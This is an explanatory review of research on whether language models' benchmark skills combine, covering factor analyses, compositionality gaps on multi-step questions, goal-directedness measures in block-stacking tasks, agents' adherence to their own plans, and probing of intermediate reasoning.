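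Naming the factors also takes judgement. Burnell and colleagues labelled the bAbI tasks as deductive reasoning, but these tasks had similar loadings on all three factors (0.44 on comprehension, 0.35 on language modelling and 0.40 on reasoning). They labelled a test of recognising toxic comments as comprehension, but it had a loading of 0.83 on reasoning. They admit that interpreting factors is somewhat subjective and that the results of any factor analysis depend on which tasks are included. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses 60 models and 44 tasks, splits broad factors such as "reasoning" and "language understanding" into several narrower ones.

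Second dimensions also vary between studies. Epoch AI's second dimension has computer-use and other agent tasks at one end and vision and advanced mathematics at the other. An Epoch researcher nicknamed it "Claudiness" because the five models at the agent end were all versions of Claude. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found several Claude models near one end of their second dimension, but the benchmarks at that end were mostly about coding and long documents, and web search was at the opposite end with competition mathematics. The ages of the benchmarks and models may be part of the reason, since two of the benchmarks at the mathematics end are competitions from 2026, while the top models at the other end include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024.

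Some apparent trade-offs result from the arithmetic. After removing the first dimension from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first dimension, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. Any five quantities that always add up to zero and have equal variances have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

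The correlations for individual pairs are more informative than their average. The remaining scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, correlated at 0.59, which could point to a shared reasoning skill. But the correlation was 0.92 among models from the year to March 2024 and 0.13 among those from the following six months. Each group had only seven or eight models, so the drop could be a real change or just noise.

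Some of the smaller factors may reflect differences in training data. When Zhang and colleagues gave all the models the same preparation, the second dimension's share fell from 13% to 7%, which suggests that part of it came from these differences. A user would notice them, but they don't divide a model into components. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports one general factor and some leftover correlations that depend on content. For example, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K are more closely correlated than the general factor predicts, probably because MMLU includes some mathematics and science.

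Showing that the factors can change separately would be better evidence for separate abilities, and Burnell and colleagues found something like this. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). However, these were mostly comparisons between different companies' models, and one small model, InstructGPT-ada, had an extreme score of −4.00 on language modelling. Finding out what the fine-tuning did would require testing the same model before and after it.

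### Ranking models and predicting what one model will do

A few benchmark scores provide much of the information needed to rank models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that five benchmarks were enough to predict the rest of a model's public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. The five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1, which cover expert knowledge, competitive programming and visual puzzles. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 newer models with a median error of 4.83 points, using only five of each model's own scores and data from before its release.

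Errors of this size are small compared with the gap between a weak and a strong model, but large compared with the gaps between the best models. The predicted scores rank 92.1% of model pairs correctly if we ignore mistakes between models whose true scores are within five points of each other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a benchmark with predictable scores may still be worth running, since it can show where a model fails or whether the model saw the questions in training.

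Being able to predict a model's scores also doesn't show how its skills work together. Suppose four agents find the bug in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of tasks, and each repairs the same percentage when someone else has found the bug. Across the four agents, finding and repairing are perfectly correlated, and one factor explains all the variance. But if an agent's two sets of successes could overlap in any way, the best agent might succeed at both parts in 60% to 80% of the tasks, and the second weakest in 0% to 40%. Adding more agents would not narrow these ranges. To narrow them, an evaluator needs each agent's results on both parts of the same tasks.

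## If a model can do every part, can it do the whole?

Researchers who test models on both whole tasks and their parts often report the compositionality gap, the share of cases in which a model gets every part right separately but the whole wrong. Take the question "In what year was the author of *Middlemarch* born?" Its two parts are who wrote *Middlemarch* (George Eliot) and when George Eliot was born (1819). If a model answers both parts correctly in separate prompts but gives the wrong year for the combined question, that question counts towards the gap.

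Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), they gave GPT-3 family models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the models consistently failed questions whose parts they could answer. The 2025 paper found the same problem in later models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on a wider range of tasks, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

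Several different calculations now go by the same name or something close to it. Suppose a model answers 100 two-part questions, with these results:

| | Whole right | Whole wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 45 | 15 |
| At least one part wrong | 10 | 30 |

The gap as defined above is 15%. Some researchers count only the questions with both parts right, which gives 15 out of 60, or 25%. Others measure the share of failures that had both parts right, which gives 15 out of 45, or 33%. A fourth method subtracts the score on the whole (55%) from the share of questions with both parts right (60%). This gives only 5 points because the ten questions that the model got right despite missing a part cancel out ten of the 15 failures that had both parts right.

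*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on questions that required information from two documents, sometimes in different languages. Depending on the languages, the model could answer both sub-questions in up to 18% of the cases where it got the full question wrong. But in up to 33% of the cases where it got the full question right, it failed the first sub-question when asked it separately. Evidently, the model could use a document without being able to state the intermediate answer it contained.

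### Common sense plus arithmetic

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines two different kinds of step, commonsense and arithmetic. In one question, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and the model must work out how many items go in a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical items must be stored there. It needs common sense to pick out the drill, the cords and the blower, and arithmetic to add 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. Each step also has its own question. The commonsense question leaves out the numbers and asks which items go in the cabinet, while the arithmetic question names those three kinds of item and asks how many there are.

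The researchers tested 61 open models with 1.5 to 141 billion parameters on 180 such questions, and reported 16 of the models in detail. These 16 got both steps right separately on 80% of the questions, on average, but got only 51% of the combined questions right. The gap, which Alazraki and colleagues calculate by subtraction, was therefore 29 points. It was no smaller for reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length:

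| Who answered | Both steps right separately | Combined question right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models trained to follow instructions | 82% | 55% | 27 points |
| Five reasoning models trained mainly on worked examples | 79% | 51% | 28 points |
| Five reasoning models trained mainly by reinforcement learning | 78% | 46% | 32 points |
| People without special expertise | 79% | 83% | −4 points |

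These gaps are too large to be explained by dependence between the steps. Llama 3.3 70B got 93.9% of the commonsense steps and 96.1% of the arithmetic steps right when they were asked separately. Even if it never failed both steps of the same question, it would have gotten both right on 90% of the questions, but it solved only 73.3% of the combined ones. Either it did worse on at least one step when both were in the same question, or the combined question required something that neither separate question tested.

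The comparison between reasoning models and other models is less reliable because Alazraki and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some models that write long chains of thought. OpenThinker2 32B, for example, got only 62% of the commonsense steps and 15% of the combined questions right, while two other reasoning models of the same size got over 90% of the steps and at least 60% of the combined questions right. If the combined question needed a longer answer than either part did, a truncated answer would look like a failure to combine the steps.

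The human scores come from 45 people, none of whom saw both a combined question and its parts. The 79% therefore comes from pairing different people's answers, which may be why it is slightly lower than the score on the combined questions. People did worse than many of the models on the separate steps but better than all 61 on the combined questions.

Questions that combine two steps of the same kind produced almost no gap. The same 16 models had a gap of less than one point on MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions by Press and colleagues, they got both parts right on 53% of the questions and the whole right on 52%. That small difference hides some failures, because the models also got some whole questions right without getting both parts right. They got both parts right in just under 20% of their failures on Bamboogle, or up to about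 9% of all questions. Such failures were much more common on AgentCoMa's mixed questions, where the models got both parts right in about three-quarters of their failures, or roughly 35% of all questions.

In AgentCoMa, asking the models to break the question into sub-questions and answer them one at a time reduced the average gap only from 29 to 27 points. In preliminary tests of eight models from OpenAI and Google, some on a smaller set of questions, none got more than 72% of the combined questions right. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do much better.

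### Is the whole only as good as the weakest part?

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Law of the Weakest Link*, tested broader skills. Their benchmark, CrossEval, covers seven skills (English, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use, long documents and Spanish) and seven pairs of them, such as coding with reasoning. It has 1,400 prompts, 100 for each skill and each pair. The prompts are open-ended, so GPT-4o marked the answers from 1 to 5, guided by other answers that experts had already marked. The researchers converted the average marks to a scale from 1 to 100.

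The study tested 17 models from 2024 or earlier, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. To see whether a combined score was closer to the stronger or the weaker skill, it used only cases where the two single scores differed by more than three points. Of the 58 combined scores in those cases, 38 were lower than both single scores. The other 20 fell between the two, but closer to the weaker one.

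Zhong and colleagues call this the "law of the weakest link". It resembles the minimum rule, but that rule would overestimate performance in the 38 cases.

One objection is that the combined prompts may be harder. To prevent this, the researchers gave every set the same mix of 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard prompts. But each capability had its own criteria for a hard prompt, so a hard prompt about a short program may be much easier than one about an entire code repository.

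Their published scores support the objection. For long documents with coding, all 11 scores that qualified for the comparison were lower than the scores for either skill alone. Across all 17 models, this pair averaged about 9 points below the weaker skill. But for tool use with coding or reasoning, all six qualifying scores fell between the two single-skill scores. If combining skills always lowered scores in itself, the results would probably not differ so consistently by type of prompt.

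The pairs that include Spanish provide a fairer test because their prompts are translations of the English ones. The 100 prompts for Spanish with reasoning require the same reasoning as the 100 for reasoning alone. The 17 models scored an average of only 1.6 points lower on the Spanish version, and five scored higher. For image recognition, the average drop was 0.6 points across the 12 models tested. These results fit the minimum rule well, since most models were better at Spanish than at reasoning or image recognition. But Spanish may be an unusually easy skill to add, so scores on other pairs could drop more even with equally hard prompts.

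Zhong and colleagues also tried changing one skill at a time while keeping the combined prompts the same. GPT-4o wrote a list of principles meant to improve a single skill and revised it 100 times. The researchers then gave the list to Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash as standing instructions. These are the scores for image recognition with reasoning:

| Model | Added instructions | Reasoning | Image recognition | Combined |
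|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | None | 56.8 | 51.0 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | For reasoning | 59.7 | 50.0 | 46.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | For images | 55.5 | 54.7 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | None | 63.3 | 56.8 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | For reasoning | 66.7 | 62.5 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | For images | 59.9 | 63.0 | 51.6 |

Haiku's combined score followed its weaker skill, image recognition. It rose when that skill improved and fell when that skill got slightly worse, even though reasoning moved in the opposite direction each time. In ten cases across all the pairs examined, one skill improved and the other declined. The combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker skill in nine of them.

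Gemini fits the rule less well. With the instructions for images, its weaker score rose from 56.8 to 59.9, but the combined score stayed almost the same. Changes of a few points on 100 prompts can also be due to chance. Because GPT-4o wrote the principles after seeing answers and marks from CrossEval itself, the models may partly have learned to write answers that the marker scores highly.

### Does the model really know the parts?

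A single correct answer doesn't prove that a model knows a fact, because the model may have guessed or may know the answer only when the question is worded a certain way. If it then fails the combined question, the compositionality gap wrongly counts this as a failure to combine facts. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) try to remove such cases with two checks, which they call gates.

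Suppose the question is whether the telephone or powered flight came first. At the first gate, the model must date each invention (1876 and 1903) correctly and consistently when asked in several wordings. At the second gate, it must correctly answer each sub-question in the form the combined question uses. If the model passes both gates and still gets the combined question wrong, Yu and colleagues call this a residual composition failure.

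Without the first gate, the overall failure rates would have been 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, depending on the model. The first gate removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed the second gate.

The simplest questions in their benchmark ask about two events at least 50 years apart. Three models knew the individual facts about equally well but got very different results on these questions:

| Model | Stable answers about single facts | Two-fact questions that passed both gates | Failed |
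|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 17 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DeepHermes-3 | 88.0% | 19 | 9 (47%) |

DeepHermes did about as well as chance at deciding which event came first. Yu and colleagues suggest that training methods may explain the difference between DeepHermes and Qwen3. DeepHermes learned to imitate written reasoning, whereas Qwen3 learned by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. But the models also differ in their architecture and training data, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

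The percentages are imprecise because the test began with only 30 two-fact questions. Qwen3 had no failures in 17 questions, but its true failure rate could still be almost 20%, and we can't tell from these results whether it is better than Qwen2.5. DeepHermes is very probably worse than both. In a small trial with questions from several subjects, Qwen3 failed 21% of the two-fact questions that passed the gates, so its perfect score doesn't hold much beyond questions about dates.

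Longer chains were much harder. Qwen3 failed 25 of 44 questions with about four facts (57%), and the models failed most questions with about eight facts. The type of question also mattered. On questions with about four facts, Qwen3 failed 38.5% of those about which events happened after a given event but 92.9% of those that required putting all the events in order.

In these tests, the models could write only one to four sentences of reasoning before answering. When Yu and colleagues turned on Qwen3's "thinking" mode, which allows up to 16,000 tokens of chain of thought, the model corrected 23 of the 32 failures they followed up. Its failure rate was then between 19% and 29% at every length from four facts to eight. The rate for putting events in order fell to 4%, but the rate for finding the events after a given one was still 53%. All of these questions had at least four facts because Qwen3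 had no two-fact failures.

The researchers also reviewed all 251 failures that had passed both gates, across models and question types. In 28% of them, the reasoning was largely correct and the problem was the scoring or the answer format. The residual composition failure rate is therefore an upper limit on how often a model can't combine facts it knows.

### Giving the model the parts

An evaluator can also supply the intermediate answers, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model can find them reliably. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics problems with a method called OracleLadder. A teacher model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, writes a roadmap of intermediate goals (milestones) for each problem. The model under test first tries each milestone alone. It then tries the full problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap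 plus the correct answer to every milestone. It gets eight attempts each time and passes if at least one is correct.

If the model can't solve the problem without help, the results put the failure into one of five categories:

| Milestones alone | Least help that was enough | Category |
|---|---|---|
| All solved | Roadmap | Roadmap gap |
| All solved | Roadmap and answers | Milestone-execution gap |
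| All solved | Nothing was enough | Composition gap |
| At least one unsolved | Roadmap, with or without answers | Missing-milestone gap |
| At least one unsolved | Nothing was enough | Capability gap |

Wang and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on 354 problems. The composition gap was the largest category for every model, with 33–48% of the problems. It is a stricter measure than the original compositionality gap because a problem counts only if the model fails even when it has all the intermediate answers.

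The roadmaps do provide useful information. One of the 8-billion-parameter models solved 96 of the problems without help, 123 with the correct roadmap, and 140 with the roadmap and its milestone answers. A roadmap from a different problem lowered the number to 78, and general advice to break the problem into steps left it at 96. The model still solved 119 when the correct roadmap came with wrong milestone answers, so the roadmap kept most of its benefit.

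Some of the composition gap comes from grading errors rather than a failure to combine the parts. The program that checked the answers sometimes rejected a correct answer because it couldn't parse it, or compared an answer with a faulty solution. GPT-5.5 reviewed the problems in the composition category and flagged 22–29% of them as grading errors, depending on the model tested. Without these, the category still contains 24–37% of the 354 problems.

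The selection of problems also makes these shares hard to generalise. The researchers began with 2,000 problems, and the teacher produced valid roadmaps for 1,024. They kept only those that an early version of Qwen3-8B failed in all eight direct attempts, even though it solved every milestone they tested at least once. This left 731 problems, of which 354 had at least two milestones to test. Because the researchers chose problems that showed a gap in one model, some gap was to be expected in similar models. The selection was also not perfectly stable, since the same model solved 76 of the 354 problems without help when it tried them again with a higher token limit.

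The gap also appeared in the three models from other families, which the selection did not directly target. When Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with each of the six models in turn, the ranking stayed much the same. The set is therefore useful for comparing models, but the shares don't measure how often models fail to combine steps in mathematics generally.

One success in eight attempts is a low bar for saying that a model can do a part. A model with a 30% chance of solving a milestone on each attempt will solve it at least once in eight attempts 94% of the time. When retries are allowed, successes on separate parts can make a model look more capable of solving the whole than it is.

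The supplied answers largely remove this problem, because the model no longer has to solve the milestones itself. To be in the composition category, it must also fail eight attempts at each of the three levels of help, or 24 in total.

A more serious problem is that the researchers never test the last step alone. Its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem, so testing it or including it in the roadmap would give the solution away. Suppose the milestones give two sides of a triangle and the angle between them, and the last step is to calculate the area. A model that doesn't know the formula would fail even if given every milestone answer. Wang and colleagues would count this as a composition gap, but the model failed because it couldn't do the last step, which they never tested separately.

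In an audit of one model, the researchers classified 18 problems as genuine composition failures. They then gave these problems, the roadmap and all the milestone answers to a different 8-billion-parameter model, the released version of Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. It solved 16 of the 18 at least once. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers, and one had wrong milestone answers.

The re-run shows that a model of similar size to the audited one could usually combine the supplied results, so most of these problems are not beyond small models. It doesn't show that the audited model could have solved them, because the re-run used a different model. Qwen3-8B clearly failed to combine results on at least one problem. It solved both milestones in all eight attempts, then failed the full problem eight times with both answers supplied. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of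 eight attempts.

Finally, the categories depend on how the teacher divides the problem. When a second teacher model wrote new roadmaps for 53 problems, gpt-oss-20b got the same result on 83% of them when given the roadmap, and on 87% when given the roadmap and answers. Most results also stayed the same when the original teacher wrote roadmaps with about four times as many milestones. But the two teachers' roadmaps led to the same category, out of five, for only 22 of 39 problems. So changing the roadmap usually doesn't change whether help is enough to solve a problem, but it often changes which gap is identified. A finer roadmap has more milestones to fail, so the same model's "composition gap" can become a "capability gap".

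### Which gaps have narrowed?

The clearest progress is on factual questions that a model must answer without a chain of thought. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which the models could not have seen combined. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

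More recent models can often combine two real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* uses questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died (86, so radon). Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. It did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models are not always better at this. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because real facts may have appeared together in the training data.

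Most users let models write out their reasoning, which helped Qwen3 a great deal with questions about dates but doesn't always help. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested four models that accept audio on finding the right segment of a recording, working out the question in it and answering it. Telling the models to follow these steps in order raised all four models' scores on factual questions by 2 to 15 points, but in mathematics two improved and two got worse. When a program looked for the answer between the required tags, MiniCPM-o gained 42 points in mathematics, mainly because it had started using the tags. When a language model extracted the answers instead, MiniCPM-o's score hardly changed.

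Even strong recent models lose some accuracy when they have to do several things at once. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts when given each task separately, then put several of them in one prompt. The tasks were unrelated, so no answer depended on another. With ten difficult science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5 scored about 7 points lower per question, on average, than when it answered them separately. Models lost little or nothing on simple factual questions.

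A 7-point drop in accuracy on each question can matter a lot if someone needs every answer to be right. If accuracy fell from 99% to 92%, and the failures were independent, the chance of getting ten questions in a row right would fall from 90% to 43%.

Stronger models generally lost fewer points. With six questions from the full science benchmark in each prompt, including some that the models could not reliably solve one at a time, Opus 5 lost 0.9 points and Qwen3.8 27B lost 4.0. A much weaker model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, lost 25.5.

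Software can also narrow a model's gap by giving it the parts of a task separately instead of all in one prompt. An agent usually runs inside a "harness", a program that builds its prompts and carries out its actions. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) used a harness that keeps a long document outside the prompt. The model writes code that divides the document into short pieces and passes them to further calls of a language model. After training only on short tasks, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters did well in this harness on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. The same model improved less without a harness. On a task for which the researchers could check the intermediate answers, accuracy on individual pieces was about as high in long documents as in short ones.

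## When the parts pass and the whole fails, what is missing?

Suppose a model finds bugs, edits code and writes tests well when each is a separate task, but rarely repairs a bug from start to finish. At least three explanations are possible. The list of parts may leave out a skill, such as planning or combining results. The model may have every skill it needs but use some of them less fully in a longer task. Or it may not reach its answers by following the listed steps, in which case its scores on those steps are weak evidence of how it does the whole task.

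An evaluator can start to tell these apart by changing the task and seeing what helps:

| What is missing | What should help | What should help less |
|---|---|---|
| A skill of planning or combining | Giving the model a plan | Urging it to try harder |
| Full use of a skill it has | Urging it to try harder | Giving it a plan it could have written itself |
| Processing that follows the listed steps | Making it write out each intermediate result | Urging it to try harder |

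More than one thing can be missing. For example, the roadmaps that Wang and colleagues supplied helped one small model with some mathematics problems, but it still couldn't solve most of them, so poor planning apparently accounted for only some of its failures.

### Skills that a model doesn't fully use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a measure for the second explanation. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. To measure it, they compare the model's score on a composite task with the score its skills should allow:

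GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π\*] − E[R_π₀]).

R is the score on the task, and E is the average over many runs. π is the model's actual policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and π₀ is a policy that picks actions at random. The maximum is over all policies π\* that have the same level of relevant capability, c, as the model. A model that makes full use of its skills scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean the evaluator had underestimated the model's skills.

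In the tasks, the model handles toy blocks by writing commands. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. Suppose the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. A random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. If the model's measuring skill should let it average 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 75%. Towers of 17 cm would score 100%, because the measure doesn't penalise a model for skills it lacks.

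Everitt and colleagues used four composite tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as tall as possible | Listing possible divisions, evaluating them, picking the best |
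| Plan and Execute | Choose a division and also build it, despite random errors and distractions | The three above, and building specified towers |
| Combined | The same, but with unknown heights | All five |

The hard part is calculating the score that the model's skills should allow. For Information Gathering, a simulation estimates each block's height by adding an error to the true height. It draws the error at random from those the model made when its only task was estimating heights. It then picks the two blocks with the highest estimates and records their true combined height. The predicted score is the average over 10,000 repetitions. The simulations for the other tasks work similarly. The one for Cognitive Effort, for example, also draws the number of divisions the model could think of and how far its choice tended to be from the best one.

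This rule combines errors instead of multiplying success rates. It assumes the errors on different blocks are independent and that the model always stacks the two blocks it believes are tallest. A model that measured carefully and then picked the wrong pair by mistake would therefore seem to lack goal-directedness, when it lacked accuracy at a step that nobody tested.

### What the block experiments found

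Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least one task, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight models took significantly fewer measurements of each block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

Measuring each block fewer times matters because each reading has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. A model comparing blocks of 8 and 8.5 cm would choose the wrong one about a third of the time with one reading of each, and about 10% of the time with nine. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then went ahead without taking them.

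When building their chosen towers, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when building was the only task but did no better than the other models on the larger task. So the shortfall depends on both the model and the step. Everitt and colleagues speculate that models may be less "impatient" with a step that comes at the end.

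Longer conversations can also make models less accurate. To test whether this explained the failures, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation at least as long as the one for the composite task. The models usually did better this way, so length can't be the whole explanation. However, leading a model through the steps also gives it the plan, so we would expect the improvement if the models had the skills and weren't using them, but also if they were bad at planning.

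In their written reasoning, the models nearly always had the right general approach, which is some evidence that bad planning didn't cause the failures. But for the three tasks with two towers, the researchers had to add a hint that the first division a model thinks of might not be the best. Realising this without a hint is arguably part of planning.

Better evidence comes from prompts that contain no information about how to solve the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its Information Gathering results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. At least part of the shortfall was therefore skill the model had but didn't use. Even with encouragement, the model scored far below the prediction, and the result covers only one model on one task.

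### What the measure assumes

The method requires a task that divides naturally into subtasks, and the way to combine them must be clear to the model. It also assumes that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. If a model took only one measurement of each block in every task, the simulation would treat its careless estimates as the limit of its skill, and the model could score 100%.

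Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support the last assumption, because otherwise the models would have shown no shortfall, or the length of the conversation would have explained it. The results show that the models used more of their ability on the small tasks than on the large ones, but not that they used all of it on the small tasks.

It can also be unclear which goal to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, partly because an observer can describe the same goal at different levels of detail. For example, winning a tennis match is a different goal from winning it within a certain time. Similarly, a model that stops measuring early may be only weakly committed to building the tallest tower, or fully committed to building a fairly tall one quickly. Everitt and colleagues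 acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short, which would conflict with measuring carefully. The score is still useful to an evaluator who wants the tallest tower, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model wasn't pursuing any goal.

The experiments date from March and April 2025, so these models are now old. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often generated the environment's replies themselves instead of stopping to receive them. In a commentary headed *GDM paper*, Thomas Kwa points out that the best models already scored over 95% and that even GPT-4 scored over 70%, so the tasks leave little room to measure improvement. He adds that the method works only when the subtask results are enough to calculate the expected score on the whole task. The blocks task meets this condition, but bug repair probably doesn't, since nobody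 has a formula that converts errors in search, editing and testing into a repair rate.

### Giving agents a plan, or making them follow it

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, separated choosing a plan from carrying it out. They tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on web, coding and simulated household tasks. In one condition, the model wrote a plan, which then became part of its prompt while it chose one action at a time. In others, a program controlled the order of work. These are DeepSeek's results on the household tasks:

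| How the agent worked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No explicit plan | 44.0% |
| Its own plan in the prompt | 48.0% |
| Program enforces a fixed plan | 55.6% |
| Program runs one step at a time and lets the model revise the rest | 63.3% |
| Program assigns subgoals to separate workers | 84.0% |
| Program tries several plans and keeps the most promising result | 91.8% |

Having a plan in the prompt helped only a little, perhaps because the agents often didn't follow it. On three of the four benchmarks, they carried out their own steps in order in only 12–45% of runs, depending on the model. (Even two people checking the runs agreed only weakly on whether an agent had followed its plan, with a kappa of 0.35.)

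The jump from 48% to 92% took more than making the agents stick to their plans. Enforcing a fixed plan raised the score by less than 8 points, and the larger gains came with methods that added revision, separate workers or extra attempts. On Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, DeepSeek's best result with an enforced method was 5.7%, about the same as with no plan (5.8%).

Plan quality, as judged by another model, was almost unrelated to success on the household tasks. This suggests that better plans wouldn't have helped much. However, most of the average quality scores were near the top of the scale, and a measure that varies so little can't predict much.

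### Wrong moves and wrong maps

A model may also fail because its internal picture of the situation is wrong. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B as it moved around a grid towards a goal square, with the whole grid in its prompt. They trained a probe, a small program, to predict what was in each square from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). Together, the predictions gave a rough version of the model's own map of the grid.

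They then checked the model's moves against both maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. If the decoded maps are accurate, more than half of the apparent lapses came from misreading the grid, so they reflect a missing skill rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That figure is probably too high. The agent has only four possible moves, and often more than one brings it closer to the goal, so some wrong moves would match a faulty map by luck. The real grid also explained the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded one (about 87% of moves compared with 82.5%). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their method, which reduced a blurred area of likely positions to a single square. When they copied activations between runs to test whether the maps affected behaviour, changes at a single layer had no effect.

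When the task had an intermediate goal, collecting a key to open a door, the same model reached the end goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Neither a missing skill nor low effort explains very well why it pursued a key it didn't need. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

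A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found cases where GPT-OSS-20B seemed to have the right information but didn't act on it. The researchers repeatedly interrupted the model's reasoning to see which move it favoured and to ask it about the grid. In 161 cases, it switched from a best move to a worse one. In 66 of these, it answered all six questions about the current state correctly both before and after the switch. In three other examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to move into it.

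The researchers asked the questions separately from the decision, so these cases may not show unused knowledge, even though they appear to. A model can work out where the wall is when asked, yet not do so when choosing a move.

### Does the model run the steps?

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* investigates this with two-step questions. In one task, the model receives an English word and has to give the Spanish translation of its opposite, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". In another, it receives a film title and has to give the director's birth year. The model must answer without writing out its reasoning, so any intermediate answer has to appear in its activations.

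A language model processes text in a series of layers and converts the last layer's output into scores for every possible next token. The researchers used a method called the logit lens, which applies the same conversion to the outputs of earlier layers. If "authentic" ranks near the top in a middle layer, before "auténtico" does, the model probably worked out the opposite first and then translated it.

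In Llama 3 3B, this pattern was clear for opposites and translations. For films, the director's name didn't show up at all, even when the model gave the right year, so the model seemed to go directly from the film to the year. For 82% of individual questions, there was either a strong trace of the intermediate answer or almost none. A second decoding method gave broadly similar results.

The researchers also tested whether the intermediate answer affected the output. They took activations from a run in which the model was translating the opposite of a different word into German and inserted them into the Spanish run. This made the original Spanish answer much less likely and the Spanish translation of the other word's opposite more likely, so the activations must have carried that opposite. Similar tests on products and the companies that make them had smaller effects.

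Which method a model uses seems to depend on how it represents the task. Language models represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to every input comes close to the answer's vector. The better this shortcut fitted a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate answer (r² = 0.65).

Direct processing could explain some puzzling results from testing the parts separately. A model that has learned to connect films with years may answer the whole question even if it can't name the director. In some cases, Gemma 3 similarly used a document without being able to state the intermediate answer. A model could also know the director and the director's birth year but fail the whole question because it has no direct connection between the film and the year.

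But the two kinds of processing were about equally accurate. Across tasks, the trace of the intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), and it often appeared when the final answer was wrong. So skipping the listed steps doesn't explain most failures on the whole task. The logit lens can also miss an intermediate answer if the model stores it in a form that the final layer can't decode.

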